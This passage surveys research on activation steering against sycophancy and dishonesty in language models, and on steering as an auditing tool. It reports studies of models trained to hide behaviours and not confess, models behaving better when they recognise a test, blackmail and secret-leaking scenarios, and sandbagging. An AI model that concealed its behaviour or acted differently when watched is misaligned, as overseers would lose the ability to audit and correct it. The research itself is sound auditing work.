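
Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, measured both the benefits and the costs of steering against sycophancy. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions in which the user suggests an answer. The prompt told the model to use its own judgement instead of blindly following the user. The steering vector came from 40 separate examples of the same kind.

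| Method | Picks user's answer | Correct, with suggestion | Correct, without suggestion | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 28% | 35% | 6.53 |
| Prompt | 56% | 34% | 34% | 6.45 |
| Vector, strength 1 | 41% | 37% | 37% | 6.45 |
| Vector, strength 1.5 | 28% | 33% | 33% | 6.13 |
| Prompt and vector, strength 1 | 18% | 32% | 31% | 6.33 |
| Prompt and vector, strength 1.5 | 9% | 23% | 24% | 6.10 |

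At steering strength 1, the prompt reduced sycophancy by 15 points, the vector by 30, and the two together by 53, which is more than the sum of the separate reductions. MT-Bench scores fell by 0.08 with the prompt, 0.08 with the vector, and 0.20 with both. The combined loss is at least roughly the sum of the separate losses, since a test with 80 questions can't reliably distinguish 0.16 from 0.20.

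The fourth and fifth rows show that the prompt with the weaker vector left less sycophancy than the stronger vector alone (18% against 28%) and lost half as much on MT-Bench, with similar accuracy. We would expect this if disturbance grows with the square of the vector's strength, because weakening the vector would then remove more disturbance than the prompt adds.

The combination can also go too far. In the last row, the model picked the user's answer 9% of the time and the correct one 23% of the time, so at least 68% of its responses were neither. Random guessing among four options would match the suggestion 25% of the time, so the steered model was probably avoiding the user's answer because the user had suggested it, or failing to give a valid answer. It was also right less often than the unmodified model, both with and without a suggestion. This setting would still rank best in the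 table on sycophancy score alone, and its MT-Bench score is hardly lower than with the vector alone.

### Adding a vector to a fine-tuned model

Steering combined less well with fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to reduce sycophancy, using the same multiple-choice data they had used to make the steering vector, and then steered the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 scored the free-text answers for sycophancy from 0 to 10.

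| Method | Probability of sycophantic choice | Sycophancy in free text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Vector | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0.42 |

On multiple-choice questions, adding the vector to the fine-tuned model slightly reduced the gain from fine-tuning. In free text, fine-tuning had no effect, and the combination did worse than the vector alone, but the scores started so close to zero that these differences mean little. In Turner's comparison, too, steering added nothing measurable to fine-tuning against sycophancy. Panickssery and colleagues did not optimise the fine-tuning, and acknowledge that with better settings steering could add even less.

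Stickland and colleagues found a similar pattern with jailbreaks. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat for harmlessness cut successful attacks from 20.3% to 14.3%, and the fine-tuned model scored 6.43 on MT-Bench. Adding a steering vector to that model cut attacks only slightly further, to 13.4%, and lowered the score to 6.17. They suggest that the vector added little because it came from data similar to the fine-tuning data. The sycophancy experiment also used similar data for both, so a vector built from different examples might add more.

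### Training a model to tolerate steering

Steering puts a model into states it never met in training. Stickland and colleagues therefore let the model practise, using a method they call KL-then-steer:

1. They built many steering vectors by contrasting sentences about unpleasant concepts, such as crime or anger, with sentences about harmless ones, such as tennis. Each vector used 5 to 10 random pairs.
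2. They ran the model on ordinary requests with one of these vectors added at a random strength, positive or negative.
3. They adjusted the model's weights, using LoRA, to reduce the KL divergence between its steered output and the original model's unsteered output. In one batch in eight, they added no vector, so that the model would also keep working normally without steering.
4. After training, they steered the model with the vector they actually wanted to use.

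The third step used 200,000 requests and took about 12 hours on one GPU. None of the practice vectors concerned sycophancy, so the results below show whether tolerance carries over to a new vector.

| Trained model | Picks user's answer | Correct, with suggestion | Correct, without suggestion | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 68% | 28% | 38% | 6.63 |
| Vector, strength 1 | 35% | 41% | 44% | 6.61 |
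| Vector, strength 1.5 | 22% | 39% | 38% | 6.24 |

At strength 1, steering lowered the trained model's MT-Bench score by 0.02, compared with 0.08 for the original model, and removed slightly more sycophancy. This left the trained model at 35% sycophancy with an MT-Bench score of 6.61. The original model would need a strength between 1 and 1.5 to reach 35%, and linear interpolation between its results at those strengths gives a score of about 6.3. The trained model's accuracy was also higher, so at this strength, training reduced the loss of capability for the same effect on sycophancy.

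At strength 1.5, however, steering lowered the trained model's score by 0.39 and the original's by 0.40. The trained model still scored higher, but only because it started higher. The strongest steering against jailbreaks cut the trained model's score from 6.63 to 5.17 and the original's from 6.53 to 4.67. The trained model lost less, but its loss was still large.

The wanted effect survives even though the training teaches the model to ignore steering vectors. Stickland and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns to ignore them only on ordinary requests, and that jailbreaks look different enough for steering to keep working. The method may therefore work less well against sycophancy, which often appears in response to ordinary requests. If the original model flatters someone who asks for comments on an essay, the training rewards the steered model for flattering them too. TruthfulQA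 questions with a suggested answer are less ordinary, so testing on them may overstate how well the method would work on everyday flattery.

Steering only the prompts that a separate safety model marks as unsafe can remove the remaining loss of performance on harmless requests, but it prevents fewer attacks. When Stickland and colleagues did this, the MT-Bench score returned to its unsteered level. Successful attacks on the trained model fell from 20.4% to 19.2%, compared with 17.7% when they steered every prompt.

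### Protecting chosen behaviours

KL-then-steer is meant to preserve everything the model does on ordinary requests. A newer method, from *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), lets a developer choose which behaviour to protect. The researchers replace the feed-forward network at the steering layer with a wider one in which few units are active at once. They train this network together with a temporary steering vector so that steering changes the target behaviour but not the responses to harmful requests, and so that all outputs stay the same when steering is off. They then discard the temporary vector and build an ordinary steering vector for the new network.

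The target was willingness to accept correction. With a vector trained only on that target, 42.46% of harmful requests succeeded on the original Gemma-3-4B and 14.42% on the modified version. On Gemma-3-12B, the share fell from 34.97% to 12.91%. The requests came from three datasets not used in training. The intended effect barely changed on the smaller model and grew on the larger one. With contrast-pair vectors, successful requests also fell on all three models tested, though the effect on willingness to accept correction varied.

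This substantially reduces a side effect, but only if the developer knew to protect against it. As with Li and Kasneci's method, a developer steering against sycophancy could instead protect agreement with true statements.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, build steering in from the start of pretraining. Their 3-billion-parameter model receives a list of features that the coming text should or should not have, through a separate channel that the conversation can influence but not overwrite. This method steered more strongly than prompting or activation steering did on comparable open models. The model also stayed fluent and withstood prompts optimised to counteract the steering. But developers have to train a new model to use this method.

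### Using the vector only during training

Preventative steering reverses the usual procedure by adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that the weights need not learn the trait. The developer removes the vector afterwards. Suppose the training data would move a model's activations 5 units towards sycophancy. If the vector supplies 4 of those units, the weights have to supply only 1, and only that 1-unit shift remains when the vector is removed.

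Chen and Arditi (2025) provide the clearest evidence that preventative steering harms capability less than run-time steering. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, they taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its original training. This raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. They used each kind of steering at the strength that brought hallucination back to its original level. Run-time steering cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered the MMLU score, while preventative steering cut accuracy only to 79% and left the MMLU score intact.

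Preventative steering during training on clean medical data, which does not encourage bad traits, reduced both sycophancy and hallucination from their original levels to about zero, with a negligible effect on MMLU. The same arithmetic may explain these reductions. If the data require no shift and the vector pushes 4 units towards sycophancy, training has to move the weights 4 units in the opposite direction, and this change remains when the vector is removed. KL-then-steer avoids such a shift by training with vectors of both signs. A developer could use the shift deliberately to make a model less sycophantic, but would still need to test the result on true claims.

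### The November 2026 audit

Chen and Arditi based their case for preventative steering on capability and trait scores. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method also affects refusals. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while adding the vector for the corresponding trait at strengths from 0 to 3. Across the strengths in each sweep, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly.

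The table gives the trait score at strength 3, and the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, at strengths 0 and 3.

| Model | Sycophancy score | Harmful requests, sycophancy vector | Hallucination score | Harmful requests, hallucination vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
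| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusals had occurred by strength 1.25, when the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied between tests. On Qwen2.5-14B, for example, success on a second test, StrongREJECT, fell from 67% to 61%, while compliance with unsafe prompts from a third, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that the model had become safer, less safe or neither, depending on the test.

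Most of the large changes were towards more refusal, but the hallucination data had probably made the models much less safe before steering was applied. Without steering, Llama answered 61% of harmful requests after training on that data and only 8% after training on the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues suggest that preventative steering may largely counteract this damage. They did not report how often the original models refused, so we can't tell whether steering restored normal behaviour or made the models refuse more than they originally did. They also used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, which would not reveal an increase in refusals of harmless requests.

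### Why the audit cannot rank the two methods

In the audit, run-time steering looks far more effective than preventative steering. It reduced trait scores to below 6% with coherence above 89%, except for hallucination on Llama, where coherence fell to 40% at strength 3. Preventative steering kept coherence steady but left trait scores between 27.9% and 94.6%.

However, Tang and colleagues applied run-time steering to the original models, whose trait scores were between 4% and 34%, while preventative steering had to counteract training data that raised the scores to between 89% and 100%. The resulting scores overlapped too little to compare the two methods' costs at equal trait scores. The team used the original models because the vectors came from their activations, but subtracting the vectors from the fine-tuned models would have made a comparison possible, as it did for Chen and Arditi.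 The audit also measured refusals and MMLU only for preventative steering.

Preventative steering's partial success may be due to how the team applied it. They steered one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer. The steering strength may also have been too low. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which used preventative steering as a baseline, tried strengths of 1 and 5 and found 5 worked better, though such numbers are hard to compare between studies. Each result in the audit comes from a single training run, so the smaller shifts in refusals, such as Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9%, may not appear in a repeat run.

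### Moving the direction into the weights

Representation tuning makes the effect of a steering vector permanent. In *Representation Tuning*, Ackerman (2024) found an honesty vector for Llama 2 13B Chat, then fine-tuned the model so that its activations in layers 11 to 17 aligned more closely with that vector. A second, weaker training signal rewarded correct answers to keep the output from degenerating.

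Run-time steering had little effect on a set of common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, while the tuned model did significantly better than the original. Ackerman also used 41 open-ended prompts, some of which invited a useful lie, such as a travel agent hiding complaints about a resort. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the tuned model more honest than the steered one in 54% and 51% of cases, and less honest in 27%, with the rest tied. With so few prompts, this gap could be due to chance. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same true and false statements made no significant difference in free text, so targeting the activations seems to have helped honesty generalise.

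The tuned model predicted encyclopedia text about as well as the original, which is some evidence against broad damage but little evidence about how it handles conversation. Ackerman noticed that the model seemed more sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and that too much tuning produced gibberish, as too much steering does. The developer therefore still has to search for a safe strength, but now through training runs, and can't reduce the strength for a single conversation once the direction is in the weights.

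### Moving the direction into the reward

A sycophancy direction can also help to choose between answers. Developers often train models with a reward model, which scores replies according to human preferences and can end up rewarding flattery. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe to detect sycophancy from the reward model's activations and subtracted its score S from the reward R:

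new reward = R − λS

Suppose a flattering reply has a reward of 2 and a sycophancy score of 3, while a candid one has a reward of 1.6 and a score of −1. With λ = 0.2, their new rewards are 1.4 and 1.8, so the candid reply now has the higher reward.

To test this, they had OpenChat-3.5 write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and kept the comment with the highest reward. They measured how much more often the feedback became more positive when the user claimed to like a poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. Choosing from more comments widened this gap under the original reward and narrowed it under the new one.

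Because the unmodified model writes every reply, this method cannot push its activations into unfamiliar states. However, it requires generating up to 32 replies and may choose a less useful one. Papadatos and Freedman leave the trade-off with performance to future work. They also did not test training a model on the new reward, which would avoid generating so many replies but could teach the model to flatter in ways the probe misses. This is a concern because, as they note, earlier research found that probes can be brittle.

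## Steering as a tool for auditing models

A steered model can be useful in an audit even if it is too damaged to release, because auditors can check what it reveals against the original model. In one set of tests, selective honesty steering roughly doubled the rate at which an automated investigator found hidden behaviours. But steering can also produce false confessions, and the UK AI Security Institute found that a vector unrelated to safety could change a model's behaviour as much as one designed for the experiment.

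### An honest copy for auditors

Steering did worse than prompting and fine-tuning in Anthropic's November 2025 study of dishonest models, but the study also explained why a method that weakens a model's other abilities might still be useful. A developer could use such a method to make a copy of its model more honest, then question the copy about the original's behaviour. If the copy's answers described cheating on coding tasks, for example, the developer could look for cheating in the original's work. Customers would never use the copy, so its poorer chemistry and writing would not affect them.

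The steered copy of the model needs to keep the abilities that the audit relies on. It has to understand the questions, describe its own behaviour clearly, and admit to something more often when it is true than when it is false.

Auditors also have practical advantages over a company running a service. They usually have access to the model's activations and time to calibrate the steering for each model. In *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, Herbster and colleagues estimate about a 90% chance that their method works very well in audits before release, compared with about 40% for running it all the time without such calibration.

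### Finding hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested honesty steering as one of many auditing tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, deferring to users who are wrong, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained all 56 models not to confess.

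The investigator was another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each target, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each combination of target and tools. The honesty tool gave the investigator two answers to each question, one normal and one steered by a vector added to every token at layer 40.

Giving the investigator an honesty steering tool lowered its success rate from 35.5% with ordinary chat alone to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false leads instead of exploring productively.

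Herbster and colleagues later tested their own honesty vector and selective rules on the 28 models trained on documents. The table compares their results with those of the best tool in the original study. That tool gives the target model varied openings written by another model and has it continue them as raw text, outside the usual chat format.

| Investigator's tools | All 56 models | Models trained on documents |
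|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% | 42–44% |
| Chat and original honesty steering | 22.3% | 35–39% |
| Chat and selective honesty steering | – | 83–91% |
| Chat and text continuation | 58.0% | 83–87% |

This strongly supports the argument about damaged copies. One of the two selective rules, the target rule, had reduced Llama's win rate on ordinary instructions to about 9%, but it still helped the investigator succeed at least 83% of the time.

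This is weaker evidence that auditors need steering, because text continuation did about as well on the same models without access to their activations. Text continuation's advantage was much smaller on models trained on example conversations, and it largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. Selective steering would be far more valuable if it worked on those models, but Herbster and colleagues report results only for the easier half of the benchmark.

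The figures also come from two teams, and they do not match exactly. For half of the document-trained models, Sheshadri and colleagues found a success rate of 40.2% with chat alone and about 29% with honesty steering, so the original tool may have been worse than it appears in the table. We also cannot tell how much of the improvement came from selectivity, because Herbster and colleagues built their vector from different data and their sweep favoured layer 26 over layer 40.

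Auditors may not need steering to detect sycophancy. The investigator reliably identified flattery through ordinary chat. It found deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs through chat, but in 41 of 64 when it could read transcripts from Petri, a tool that automatically runs long test conversations with a model.

### How much a confession is worth

Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, and the benchmark doesn't penalise the investigator for wrong guesses. A real audit differs on both points. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a serious hidden behaviour, and steering makes 85% of those models and 20% of the other 950 confess to one. Auditors would get roughly 42 true confessions and 190 false ones, so only 18% of the confessions would be true.

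An auditor can tolerate false confessions by treating each confession as a hypothesis to test on the unsteered model, not as a final verdict. Sheshadri and colleagues note that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one, so a tool that supplies plausible hypotheses can be valuable even if many are false. But time for checking is limited, and the original honesty vector seems to have produced so many false leads that checking them took time the investigator would otherwise have used well.

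### Honest alternatives for LLM judges

Steering can also give an LLM judge a second answer for comparison. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) steer a model to write a more honest alternative to its own response, then show the judge both. They designed this method for sycophancy and manipulation, which often involve a slight bias rather than a clear falsehood. Their post, *Steering Vectors Can Help LLM Judges Detect Subtle Dishonesty*, also introduces prompts meant to provoke subtle manipulation.

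For example, a user might ask whether to leave a secure job to write novels. The original answer praises the user's courage and mentions the poor pay near the end, while the steered answer begins with the pay. Neither contains a false statement, but the comparison makes the original answer's slant easier to see.

The steered answer never reaches a user, so it can be somewhat clumsy without doing harm. Off-target effects are a bigger problem. If the vector reduces agreement in general, the steered answer will dispute some of the user's correct claims, and the judge may wrongly conclude that the original answer was sycophantic. Researchers can check for this by including honest original answers and counting how often the judge calls them sycophantic.

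### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Auditors also steer models to suppress their awareness of being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a program expects) to Python code during tests but not in ordinary use. Steering could suppress the model's awareness of the test and make it act as if it were in ordinary use.

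Anthropic has used this approach before releasing models. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it mentioned being tested less often. The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a larger set of experiments with four vectors. One vector came from a pair of prompts, one describing the assistant as being tested in a simulated conversation and the other describing it as simply having a conversation. The researchers subtracted this vector at every layer.

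This "testing" vector made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more in automated audits. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The steered model misbehaved more than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 but less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three vectors had much smaller effects.

In three scenarios that tempted Opus 4.6 to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever steering vector the researchers used. Sycophancy and cooperation with deceiving users also stayed near zero. If steering suppressed test awareness, this is good evidence that the model was not hiding sycophancy during tests.

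Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in cooperation with misuse. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in ordinary use than in tests. Alternatively, the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. It would then do the same in ordinary use, and steering would have removed a working safeguard.

### Checks for damage and remaining awareness

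The researchers chose a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest at which garbled or strange outputs remained negligible. On this scale, 1 matches the average length of activations in the middle layer. They also steered with random control vectors, built from pairs of sentences about subjects such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. These had much smaller effects on the audits than the testing vector.

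A third check used two sets of biology questions from LAB-Bench, mainly to see whether the model had been deliberately underperforming. If it had, suppressing test awareness might raise its scores. The scores did not change significantly, which is also evidence against serious damage to capability. But damage could have hidden a gain from the model trying harder.

The researchers then tested whether steering had removed the model's awareness of being tested or only stopped the model from mentioning it. They used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, on 50 random tokens from each answer in the blackmail test. They counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions suggested it. By this measure, steering substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but it remained fairly common.

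This measure may overstate the problem. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness for just 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag 64% of answers from a completely unaware model. Still, the result makes the lack of blackmail less reassuring, since the steered model may have behaved well because it still recognised the test.

A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it knows it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models in similar scenarios and found that most rarely mentioned being tested. It also found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, and that removing instructions to reflect on its own thinking eliminated a model's awareness, even in capable models. Rewriting the test may therefore sometimes work better than steering the model.

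### The UK replication

In the post *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*, the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team, run by Bloom, repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the post, the team used the blackmail scenario and tested both Anthropic's pairs and many unrelated controls.

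One control was a steering vector made from two sentences about placing a book on a bottom or top shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led the model to blackmail, while under steering towards the top shelf it never did and often remarked that the scenario was a test. The effect was about as large as that of a vector made from Hua and colleagues' prompts to suppress test awareness. Some effects grew and then shrank as the steering strength increased.

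The team monitored scores on math problems and on BFCL, a test of software tool use, to make sure steering did not cause a catastrophic loss of ability. A vector can evidently pass such checks and still change a model's behavior in a safety test.

These findings are consistent with the Opus 4.6 results. The random controls had much smaller effects on Opus 4.6's audits than the testing vector did, and no vector made the model commit blackmail at a meaningful rate. The UK team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour during tests. But a developer cannot assume that an unrelated vector is neutral. Preliminary results suggest that changing what the model thinks a test is for may work at least as well as changing whether it thinks there is a test.

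### Off-target effects and causal claims

Off-target effects of steering harm users when they occur in a product, and in an audit they can also be mistaken for the effect being tested. Suppose subtracting a test-awareness vector raises the blackmail rate from 5% to 25%. The rate might have risen because the model was less aware of being tested, because the vector directly made it more willing to do harm, or because steering disrupted the model generally. Only the first would show that the model had been behaving well because it recognised the test.

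Control vectors help to separate these explanations, but researchers need to report the spread of the controls' effects as well as the average. If one control raises the blackmail rate by 20 percentage points and another lowers it by 20, their average effect is zero. Compared with that average, a designed vector that raises the rate by 20 points would look highly specific, even though one of the controls had the same effect.

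The number of controls matters too. Suppose a team tests four designed vectors and k controls, and none has any special connection with the behaviour. The largest increase is then equally likely to come from any of them, so it comes from a designed vector with probability

4 ÷ (4 + k)

With four controls, that probability is 50%. The team would need 76 controls to reduce it to 5%. The size of the gap is also evidence, so fewer controls can be enough to convince if a designed vector has a much larger effect than every control.

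A September 2026 experiment shows how much the answer can depend on the behaviour. In *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, researchers built a vector for Qwen3.6-27B from pairs of prompts, one with a script as the grader and one with a person. A commenter compared this vector with a random one of the same length. The table gives the results for subtracting and adding each vector at a strength of 0.3. Subtracting the grading vector steers towards a human grader.

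| Behaviour | Grading vector subtracted | Grading vector added | Random vector subtracted | Random vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes a person's death in a test scenario | 14% | 84% | 54% | 36% |
| Leaks secrets in a test scenario | 34% | 92% | 94% | 48% |
| Correct on TruthfulQA | 88.1% | 79.6% | 85.3% | 85.7% |

On TruthfulQA, the grading vector changed the score by 8.5 points and the random vector by 0.4, so the effect seems specific to the direction. But the grading vector changed the rate of leaking secrets by 58 points, and the random vector changed it by 46. The percentages are consistent with 50 runs per setting, and a 46-point change is too large to be chance with that many runs. One random vector is too few to show how large their effects usually are.

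In some of the TruthfulQA reasoning examined in the original study, the model worked out the correct answer but chose a common misconception, reasoning that a trivia test would mark the misconception as correct. Steering with a vector about grading can thus make a model less honest without changing its knowledge. Steering towards a human grader made the model less violent and, at moderate strengths, more truthful, but lower-confidence results on three benchmarks suggest it also became more sycophantic.

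Another problem is that contrast pairs can differ in more ways than researchers intend. The commenter pointed out that the prompts changed both who graded the answer and whether the grader rewarded correctness or overall quality. Separate vectors for these two differences had cosine similarities of 0.66 and 0.76 with the original grading vector. Anthropic's testing pair has a similar ambiguity because one prompt mentions both a test and a simulated conversation. Subtracting the vector could make the model treat the user as more real and also make it less aware of a test.

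A direction that reliably detects test awareness may not control the behaviour of interest. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* tested a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that distinguished prompts framed as tests from those framed as ordinary use with an AUROC of about 0.81. As the title indicates, the direction did not detect deliberate underperformance.

### Models that notice the steering

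Audits that use steering usually assume that the model cannot tell when its activations have been changed. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report when a steering vector was present and which concept it represented. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not seen in training and named the concept in 71.2% of cases, with no false alarms on unsteered controls.

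These models needed special training to detect steering, so ordinary models may be much worse at it. But a model that detects steering might infer that it is being tested, even when the test is meant to be hidden. Auditors could check for this by asking steered and unsteered copies whether they detect anything unusual.

A simple prompt may also work better than steering. The model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) produced a specific marker when it recognised a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not a test reduced the marker almost to zero, while steering vectors were less effective. Telling it that it was in deployment also had a weaker effect, perhaps because a company can still test a deployed model. Auditors can use both prompting and steering and check whether the results agree, since the two methods are likely to have different side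 effects.

### The case for steering in a service

Herbster and colleagues argue that steering could protect a service against dishonesty whatever its cause. Filters on prompts and answers may miss a change that did not come from the user's input, and developers have to anticipate a threat to train against it. Any misbehaviour must pass through the model's activations before it appears in the text, so a developer could correct it there. They are right about this, but the same direction may not work for every cause. The team gives about even odds that its honesty vector works on forms of misalignment the team did not test.

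Activation capping is a gentler way to intervene. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed it to keep a model in its usual role as an assistant, not specifically to make it honest or less sycophantic. They found a direction, the Assistant Axis, that distinguishes the normal assistant from other characters the model can play. Capping raises an activation that falls too low along this direction and leaves all others alone. If v has length 1 and τ is the threshold, the rule is

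h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v)v

where h·v is the activation's position along the axis. With a threshold of 3, an activation at 1 moves to 3, while one at 5 stays where it is. This is the same as the mirror rule at α = 0.5, if both use the same direction and boundary. Herbster and colleagues used α = 4 for honesty on Llama, which moves each affected activation eight times as far.

Capping should therefore do less damage at any one layer, but Lu and colleagues had to apply it at several layers at once to get a useful effect. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions in a sample of 912,000 responses because it gave the best trade-off between safety and capability. That threshold is close to the average position of the normal assistant's responses, so capping probably changes much ordinary text slightly.

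A threshold that suits one group of users may not suit another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that English-calibrated thresholds for capping Qwen3-32B at layers 46 to 53 do not transfer to other languages. Capping will alter ordinary answers in languages where the model's normal activations lie below the English threshold, but where they lie far above it, the model can drift a long way before capping takes effect.

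### What a service would need

To steer a live model, a company needs access to the model's activations and software that can change them while serving many users. Black describes vLLM-Lens, an add-on that supports steering in the model-serving program vLLM. It was 8 to 44 times faster than existing research tools on a single GPU, although a planned version of one of those tools closes that gap. The comparison was with other research tools, not with an unsteered model, so it does not measure how much steering slows a live service.

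Each activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers. Checking and moving one activation takes about 33,000 operations, while producing a token takes roughly 140 billion. Any noticeable delay would come from interrupting optimised software, and a company would have to measure the delay on its own system.

Each new model needs its own sweep, and how well the method works may also depend on the type of model. Herbster and colleagues tested only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. They do not know whether the method works on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They also have not settled how to steer a model's reasoning before it answers, though small experiments looked promising.

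After release, the company would need to monitor how often selective steering activates, broken down by language and type of request. A sudden rise could mean that the model has become less honest or that the rule is misclassifying harmless text. Comparing answers with and without steering on a small sample of requests would help distinguish the two. Users may also try to evade the rule with prompts that produce dishonest answers while keeping activations on the honest side of the boundary. Herbster and colleagues leave open whether this is possible.

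Anthropic ran its experiments on Opus 4.6 as part of its assessment of the model, and the other results come from research on open models. None of these studies documents a commercial service that steers its model against sycophancy or dishonesty.
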